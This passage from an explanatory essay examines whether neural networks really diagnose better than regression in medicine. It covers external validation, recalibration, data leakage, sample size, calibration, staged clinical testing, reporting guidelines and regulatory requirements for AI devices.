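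With the fullest set, logistic regression had the best median AUC on new datasets, at 0.757, compared with 0.735 for a random forest and 0.732 for a support vector machine. The neural network also scored lower than logistic regression, and single decision trees stayed below 0.70. The comparison somewhat disadvantaged the flexible methods, because the researchers left them at their default settings and the average dataset had only about 735 patients. But many hospitals that build a model have no more patients than that.

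A 2026 study of liver disease is closer to diagnosis. Angelakis, De Vito and colleagues (2026), in *Machine-Learning-Enhanced Non-Invasive Testing for MASLD Fibrosis*, tried to detect advanced scarring in people with fatty liver disease, which a biopsy had confirmed or excluded. Doctors often use the FIB-4 formula for this:

FIB-4 = (age × AST) / (platelets × √ALT)

FIB-4 estimates liver scarring from age, platelet count and the liver enzymes AST and ALT, and a score above 1.3 calls for further tests. The researchers trained a network with 354 weights on data from 486 Chinese patients and gave the same data to TabPFN. Both models received those four values and the FIB-4 score. The test patients were 147 people from Malaysia, 31 with advanced scarring, and 97 from India, 32 with advanced scarring.

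| Method | AUC, Malaysia | AUC, India |
|---|---|---|
| FIB-4 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| Small neural network | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| TabPFN | 0.81 | 0.69 |

In the paper's abstract, the small network ranks first in both countries, with AUCs of 0.77 and 0.67. Those AUCs were calculated at a single cut-off, and the 50% cut-off used for TabPFN suited it badly, which lowered its score. In Malaysia, TabPFN correctly ruled out advanced scarring in 92% of the patients without it but found only 45% of those with it. Over all cut-offs, the old formula did better in Malaysia and the two networks did better in India. Each group had only about 30 patients with advanced scarring, so either result could be due to chance.

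GPT-4o answered only yes or no, so the fair comparison is with FIB-4 at a single cut-off. FIB-4 scored 0.75 in Malaysia and 0.60 in India. GPT-4o scored 0.73 and 0.57, and 0.75 and 0.63 after further training on the Chinese patients. The prompt included each patient's FIB-4 value and the 1.3 cut-off, so GPT-4o may largely have been applying FIB-4.

The small network's predicted risks held up less well in Malaysia and India than its ranking of patients. Its Brier score in Malaysia was 0.18, worse than the 0.17 from giving every patient there the average risk of 21%. A likely reason is that the researchers gave ill patients more weight during training because they were the minority, which pushes predicted risks up. In India the network scored 0.22, the same as giving everyone the average risk.

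Angelakis and colleagues did not include a logistic regression on the same five values, so it is unclear whether the gain in India needed a network. They mention that the team that first published these patients' data had fitted a logistic regression to routine blood markers, and that it beat FIB-4.

On this evidence, I doubt that neural networks inherently lose more accuracy than regression when used in another hospital or a later year. The input data seem to matter more. Eight values typed in by a doctor contain few clues about which hospital they came from, whereas most areas of an X-ray can be used to identify the hospital. Networks are exposed to more of these shortcuts because they are the usual choice for raw images. The regression on image features in the COVID-19 study had access to the same clues and failed in the same way.

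### What local patients can repair

Recalibration on local patients works about equally well for both kinds of model. This was true in the stroke data described earlier, and Ebrahim found the same for deaths among hospital patients with infections, where the death rate was 4.9% in the training group and 19% in the new one. Before recalibration, the average gap between predicted and observed risk was 12 to 14 percentage points for both the penalized regression and the foundation models, and the regression's gap was smaller than TabPFN-3.5's by about half a point or less. Recalibration on 500 local patients cut the gap to about 3 points.

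Models can need correction for more than a shift in disease frequency. Ebrahim also predicted deaths among trauma patients at hospitals that contributed no training data. Even with 3,000 training patients, every model's predicted risks were too extreme at these hospitals, with typical calibration slopes of 0.70 to 0.85. Recalibration can correct this too.

Recalibration does not change how a model ranks patients, so it would have left the Epic model's AUC in Michigan at 0.63 and the COVID-19 network's in Spain at 0.76. Only new training or better inputs can raise those figures, and that takes many more patients than recalibration. At Michigan's sepsis rate, 500 stays contain about 33 cases. That may be enough to estimate the two numbers recalibration needs, but probably not to retrain a network like the X-ray networks of Zech and colleagues, which each had almost seven million weights.

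## What must a study show before such a claim can be trusted?

A claim that a neural network diagnoses better than a regression should hold for patients whose data were not used to fit either model. *Mapping risk of gambling disorder in older adults* (Granero, Fernández-Aranda and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on 745 people seeking treatment for gambling and 136 controls without gambling problems. Each model received 28 characteristics per person, mostly scores from personality and symptom questionnaires. The network, which had eight hidden units, reached an AUC of 0.987 and the regression 0.977, and the paper lists the network's advantage among its highlights. The study meets some of the requirements for such a claim but not others.

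### Test patients the model has never seen

Both AUCs come from all 881 people, including those whose data the researchers used to fit the models. They fitted the network on 60% of the people, used another 30% to monitor its training, and held out the last 10%. On the 90 people held out, the network's AUC was 0.890. That figure is very uncertain because only 12 of them were controls, but the researchers also repeated the whole procedure on 100 random splits, and the average AUC was 0.844. The network's AUC was therefore 0.143 lower on new people, a drop about 14 times as large as its lead over the regression.

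Granero and colleagues did not test the regression on held-out people. The regression has 29 weights to the network's 250, so it had less room to overfit and may well be the better model.

Testing a model on its own training patients is the crudest form of data leakage, in which a model gets information during training that it would not have in use. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, distinguish eight types:

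- There is no separate test set.
- Researchers prepare the data, for example by filling in missing values, before they separate the test patients.
- They use all the patients to choose the most promising characteristics.
- The same record appears in both the training and the test data.
- The model receives information it should not have. One study predicted high blood pressure from data that included the use of drugs for high blood pressure.
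- Some test records are older than the training records, so a model meant to predict the future has already seen it.
- Training and test records depend on each other. A study that predicted gene mutations from tissue samples used the same patients in both sets.
- The test patients differ from those the claim is about. A study on diagnosing autism left out the borderline cases, which are the hardest to diagnose.

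Choosing a model's input characteristics before setting aside the test group can make a useless model look accurate. Suppose researchers measure 5,000 substances in the blood of 50 ill and 50 healthy people, none of which is related to the disease. By chance, the best substance will have an AUC of about 0.72. If the researchers pick the ten best and only then set aside a fifth of the people for testing, a model that combines the ten will score above 0.9 on those people, because their data were used to pick the ten. If the researchers set the test group aside first, the model will score about 0.5.

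A study must show that it set aside its test records before balancing the data. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients are ill, and researchers copy the ill patients' records until there are 950 to match the 950 healthy ones. If they then put a random fifth of all the records in the test set, practically every ill record there has a copy in the training set. A network with hundreds of weights can memorise these records, while a regression with ten weights mostly can't, so this mistake alone can make the network score higher.

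Kapoor and Narayanan found leakage in 294 papers from 17 fields. By May 2024, the list on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* had reached 648 papers from 30 fields. The list includes 39 of the 50 papers in one radiology review and 21 of the 24 in a medical one. Most of the affected fields are medical. *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle* attributes this to medicine checking its published work more carefully than other fields do.

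The total of 648 is rough. It may be too high, because it includes 48 studies from the review by Christodoulou and colleagues whose validation was biased or unclear, and some of these may have been sound. It may also be too low, because most reviewers read only the papers, and many errors are visible only in the code.

Leakage can also change which method appears to perform better. Kapoor and Narayanan reanalysed four papers that compared regression with more complex models, such as random forests, for predicting civil wars. After they corrected the leakage, the complex models did not do substantially better than regression in any of the four. According to Princeton University, nobody could have found these errors by reading the papers. Four papers from political science are weak evidence of how often this happens in medicine, but leakage works the same way in both fields.

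### A regression that could have won

Granero and colleagues gave both models the same inputs, which Google's researchers had not done in their headline comparison on hospital records. But the regression assumed every score had a straight-line effect, with no interactions and no penalty on large weights. The software chose the network's number of hidden units, from 1 to 50.

A serious rival has splines for the continuous measurements, the interactions that doctors already know about, a penalty, and as much tuning as the network gets. Nested cross-validation keeps the tuning honest:

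1. Researchers split the patients into ten parts and set one aside.
2. Within the other nine, they run a second cross-validation to choose the best settings for each model.
3. They refit each model with its best settings and test both on the part they set aside.
4. They repeat this until each of the ten parts has served as the test set.

Nested cross-validation with 50 settings per model and ten parts at both levels takes about 5,000 fits per model, which is feasible for small tables on an ordinary computer. The researchers have to repeat every step inside the loop, including filling in missing values and selecting input variables.

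Readers of many papers cannot check any of this. Hu and colleagues note that more than half of the studies in the 2019 review did not clearly report how they had tuned their models. They also point out that many papers label any regression with a penalty as machine learning. A paper reporting that machine learning beat regression could therefore have compared two forms of logistic regression.

The methods must also be tested on the same patients. *Appraising Artificial Intelligence Studies in Dental and Maxillofacial Imaging* describes QUADAS-C, a tool for judging studies that compare the accuracy of two or more tests. Its questions cover whether each patient received both tests or was randomly assigned to one, and whether the people interpreting one test knew the result of the other. The question about knowing the other result matters most when a network is compared with doctors.

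### Enough patients

Richard Riley and colleagues have worked out how many patients a regression needs before its risks are likely to hold up in new patients. Their central formula is

n = P / ((S − 1) × ln(1 − R²/S))

where P is the number of weights, R² measures how much of the variation in the outcome the model explains, and S is the calibration slope that the researchers want in new patients. The usual target for S is at least 0.9, and the rule sets it higher if the model would otherwise seem to explain noticeably more than it really does.

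Granero and colleagues used this method with 28 weights and an R² of 0.39 and got a minimum of 750 people, which corresponds to an S of about 0.931. They had 881 and concluded that this was enough. But 28, the number of characteristics, is the right count only for the regression. The network has 250 weights, and because the required sample grows in proportion to the number of weights, the same formula gives about 6,700 people. This is only a rough guide, since the formula was designed for regression and stopping the training early makes a network behave as if it had fewer weights. The R² is also uncertain, because it comes from the 90 people held out.

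Most studies have too few patients even by the standard for regression. Hu and colleagues cite a 2023 review in which 73% of regression models for yes/no outcomes had fewer patients than the recommended minimum. They also cite a study in which random forests needed more than 20 times as many cases per characteristic as regression did. *Machine Learning for Predicting Delayed Graft Function and Graft Survival*, a review of prognosis after kidney transplants, found that 104 of 156 models had too few events for the number of characteristics the researchers had tried.

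A small sample also makes predictions for individual patients unstable. Suppose that 20 of a study's patients end up in the same branch of a decision tree and that their true risk of being ill is 20%. If researchers repeated the study 100 times with new patients, between one and eight of the 20 would be ill in about 98 of the repetitions. The tree could therefore give a new patient in this branch a risk of 5% or 40%, depending on who took part in the study. The AUC may hardly change between repetitions, so it may not reveal the problem. Researchers can estimate this instability by refitting the model on many bootstrap resamples and recording how much each patient's predicted risk varies.

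For calibrated risks, even the 3,000 patients in the largest of Ebrahim's simulated samples were often too few.

### Risks that are right and worth acting on

A study should show a calibration plot for new patients. Some papers instead report the p-value of a Hosmer–Lemeshow test, which compares expected and observed cases in ten groups of rising risk, and treat a non-significant result as proof of good calibration. In Ebrahim's simulations, this test detected a problem only about 35% of the time when the predicted risks were off by one percentage point on average. An error of that size is large when the disease rate is 3%.

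Calibration also depends on who is in the study. Granero and colleagues report that both of their models were well calibrated, but 85% of their participants had a gambling disorder because the researchers recruited patients and controls separately. The paper cites estimates that 0.01% to 10.6% of people aged 60 or over have had the disorder at some point. In a clinic where 1% have it, a person the network rates at 98% risk would have a true risk of about 8%, assuming that patients and controls there resemble those in the study. That assumption is doubtful because 80% of the controls were women and 83% of the patients were men. The models did not receive sex as an input, but any questionnaire score on which men and women differ would have helped to separate the groups.

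When a disease is rare, researchers often balance the training data, which distorts the predicted risks. If 5% of patients are ill and researchers copy their records until they make up half the data, the predicted odds of disease rise 19-fold for everyone. A patient with a true risk of 1% then gets a prediction of 16%, and one with a true risk of 5% gets 50%. A doctor who acts at a predicted risk of 10% would be acting at a true risk of 0.6%. Subtracting 2.9, the natural logarithm of 19, from each predicted log-odds corrects this. The network for liver scarring in the previous section probably had a similar fault.

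Balancing the test data is worse still, because it makes the results misleading. A test with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80% has a positive predictive value of 82% in a balanced test set but 19% when 5% of patients are ill. The questions for judging a study in *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) include whether the developers recalibrated the model after balancing and whether they tested it on data they had not balanced.

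A study should report net benefit as well as calibration, at the risk thresholds where doctors would act. *Identification of undiagnosed valvular heart disease in the community*, a review of 33 diagnostic models, found only one tool whose developers had examined net benefit. In one analysis, they reported it for thresholds from 1% to 99%. No doctor would wait for a 99% risk before ordering an ultrasound scan of the heart, so results at the few thresholds where doctors disagree about ordering one would be more useful.

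### A stated disturbance and a stated dose

A study of robustness has to state the kind and amount of damage to the data and test every method in the same way. The amount should match the errors seen in practice. High-sensitivity troponin tests, for example, by definition have a random error of at most 10% at the upper limit of normal, which is 1.4 nanograms per litre when the limit is 14. Adding errors of that size shows how a model would perform on results from a good laboratory, and adding larger errors shows when it starts to fail.

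In a convincing experiment on chest pain patients, researchers could delete 10%, 20% and 40% of the values at random, and separately add random errors of the same sizes. They would give identical damaged copies of the data to a neural network, boosted trees and a carefully built regression, and repeat this with several random draws. They would run the experiment once with damage only in the test data, to imitate a move to a hospital with worse records, and once with damage in the training data too. At each level of damage, they would report each method's AUC and calibration slope, how far both had fallen, and a confidence interval for the difference between the methods' declines.

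Simulated damage includes only the faults that the researchers thought of. Few would have thought of the inverted X-ray images at one New York hospital, so a study that claims robustness also needs to test the method on patients from somewhere else.

Researchers rarely report how their programs cope with poor data, even in trials. *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI* reviewed trials of systems such as chatbots. None of the trials to which this applied described how they handled poor-quality input, and 36.5% reported an analysis of the system's errors.

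### From stored records to a randomised trial

A diagnostic program can go through five stages of testing, each of which can expose faults that the stage before it would miss.

| Stage | What researchers do | Faults it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Internal validation | Test on other patients from the same source | Overfitting |
| External validation | Test on patients from another place or time | Shortcuts, different equipment, different recording habits |
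| Silent prospective test | Run the program on live data and hide its output from staff | Results that arrive late or in another format |
| Early live use | Show the output to a few doctors | Misunderstood or ignored advice, extra work |
| Randomised trial | Assign patients or clinics by chance to care with or without the program | Accurate output that does not help patients |

The silent test, in which the program runs on current patients without showing doctors its answers, is the easiest to overlook. An archive holds each patient's final record, but a program in an emergency department may have to answer before the second troponin result arrives or the doctor has written a note. The test need not take long. A department that sees 100 patients with chest pain a week, 10% of them with an infarction, will collect 100 infarctions in ten weeks. If the program finds 90 of them, its sensitivity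 is probably between 83% and 94%. Hundreds of hospitals had already installed the Epic Sepsis Model when the Michigan study showed how many cases it missed there.

Readers cannot tell from the word "validated" which of these stages a model has passed. Moons and colleagues point out that computer scientists usually use "validation data" to mean the data they tune a model on, and doctors would regard that tuning as part of developing the model. Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024) write in *TRIPOD+AI statement*, "There is no such thing as a validated prediction model." Good results in one hospital and year do not show that a model will work in another hospital or a later year.

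Few models reach external or prospective validation. *Performance of prediction models for delayed union and nonunion after fracture*, a review of prognosis, found that 56 of 97 sets of results came only from the patients used to build the model. Another 28 had internal validation, and 13 had external validation. In *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, a review of prognosis in sepsis, three of 75 studies included a prospective evaluation.

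The number of stages a study must pass depends on its claim. To show that a network is more accurate than a regression, a study needs a good external validation of both, and a silent test makes the evidence stronger. A randomised trial, such as MASAI for mammograms, is necessary to show that patients benefit, but not to show that the network is more accurate.

### Guidelines and how often studies follow them

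Several checklists cover different stages and uses:

- TRIPOD+AI lists 27 items that a report on a prediction model should contain, for both diagnosis and prognosis and for both regression and machine learning.
- STARD-AI, which Sounderajah, Guni and Liu (2025), in *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*, present with many co-authors, sets minimum reporting criteria for studies that measure the accuracy of an AI test.
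- DECIDE-AI covers early live use, including safety and the way staff work with the system.
- CONSORT-AI is for reports of randomised trials. It adds 14 items to the standard checklist, among them the version of the algorithm and the handling of input data, according to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*.
- PROBAST+AI is a tool for judging quality rather than reporting. It has 16 questions on how researchers developed a model and 18 on how they tested it, in four areas: participants, predictors, outcome and analysis.

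A complete report can still describe a weak comparison. Granero and colleagues state that they followed TRIPOD+AI, and they describe their methods openly enough for a reader to see that the two main AUCs were calculated on data that included the training set.

Trials come closest to full reporting. *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions* found that 65 trials reported a median of 90% of the items on the CONSORT-AI checklist, although only ten reported using it and only three of the 52 journals endorsed or required it. Studies that develop models report less. In *Machine learning-based COVID-19 prognostic models lag behind in reporting quality*, regression studies reported 38% of the items on the older TRIPOD checklist and machine-learning studies 28% of those on TRIPOD+AI, but the gap is hard to interpret because the checklists differ. *Artificial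 Intelligence and Machine Learning in Sexual Health and Dysfunction*, a review of 28 studies of cancer patients, found that the studies reported an average of 60% of the TRIPOD+AI items, but only seven reported on class imbalance.

The next table shows how often researchers took three of the steps above, according to the reviews of heart valve disease, kidney transplants, sepsis and fractures. Only the heart valve review concerns diagnosis. A dash means there is no comparable figure.

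| Subject | Models or studies | Checked calibration | Validated externally | Assessed clinical usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undiagnosed heart valve disease | 33 | 33% | 64% | one tool |
| Results of kidney transplants | 156 | 45% | 27% | 19% |
| Outcomes of sepsis | 75 | 51% | – | 49% |
| Fractures that heal badly | 97 | – | 13% | – |

The overall verdicts in such reviews are less informative. Reviewers using the original PROBAST tool judged 208 of 212 transplant reports and all 77 fracture studies to be at high risk of bias. A study gets this verdict if it fails in any one of the four areas, so the verdict does not distinguish a study that left out a calibration plot from one that tested its model only on the training patients.

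### What regulators require

In the United States, most AI devices reach the market through the Food and Drug Administration's 510(k) route. The manufacturer must show that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, which may itself have little clinical evidence. The manufacturer doesn't have to run a prospective trial or show that its network beats a simpler model. A device with no equivalent already on sale must take the stricter De Novo or premarket approval route.

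In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) searched for trials of every AI device the FDA had authorised by December 5, 2025. They linked 34 devices (2.5%) to registered trials, four of which were retrospective according to the paper's table. Radiology accounted for 1,059 of the devices and three of the trials. The main outcome in 28 of the 34 trials was accuracy or another substitute for patients' health. Three trials, covering 0.2% of all devices, measured outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death or serious illness.

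These shares are probably too low. Abulibdeh and colleagues found registered trials through links in the agency's summaries of the devices, so they would miss trials that hospitals and universities ran independently, as in MASAI. An earlier review of 903 devices used the evidence described in those summaries. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* reports that this review found 8% of the clinical studies were prospective and 2% were randomised. If those percentages refer to the 505 devices with a reported clinical study, about 40 devices had prospective evidence and about ten had a randomised trial, or roughly 4% and 1% of all 903. The share of devices with such evidence is very small in both counts, although the figures differ.

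In the European Union, diagnostic software needs a CE mark under the Medical Device Regulation, and for most of it an independent body must review the manufacturer's evidence. The evidence should be proportionate to the risk, but *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* says that regulators have given little guidance on suitable methods. The EU AI Act adds duties on data quality, human oversight, accuracy and robustness for AI in devices that need this independent review. As adopted in 2024, the Act applies these duties from August 2, 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to August 2, 2028 at the latest.

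Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency applies general device regulations from 2002. In 2024 it started the AI Airlock, a scheme in which it works out with manufacturers how to gather evidence on AI devices.

### Are these demands too slow and costly?

Developers have good reasons to avoid long studies. Abulibdeh and colleagues describe start-ups on short funding cycles, whose investors value a regulator's clearance far more than evidence of benefit, and health insurers that pay for cleared devices whether or not they help patients. A trial can take years while the developer updates the software every few months, so its result may apply to a version no longer in use. Researchers studying rare diseases may never find the thousands of patients that the formulas require.

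Most of the requirements, however, take little work. Researchers can keep the test patients separate, build a regression with splines and a penalty, plot calibration and calculate net benefit in days or weeks, using data they already have. Trials can also be cheap if they are run within routine care, as the Busan and ARISE studies of ECG programs were.

Devices that skip clinical testing may be recalled more often. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) followed the same 903 devices and found that manufacturers had recalled 2.6% of those with a clinical study and 7.8% of those without one. Device type may explain part of this difference, because devices that combine software with hardware were recalled far more often (12.1%) than software alone (2.1%). For a typical device in their adjusted model, the estimated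 chance of a recall within a year was 3.7% with a clinical study and 4.9% without, and the uncertainty around both figures was much larger than the gap between them. The recall data are therefore only weak evidence that clinical testing reduces recalls.

The objection is strongest against requiring a new randomised trial for every program and every update. A developer can instead test each new version on the same external patients as the old one, then run it on live data without showing doctors the results, and reserve trials for programs that would change what doctors do. For rare diseases, hospitals can pool their patients. If there are still too few, a claim that a network is better would have to wait.
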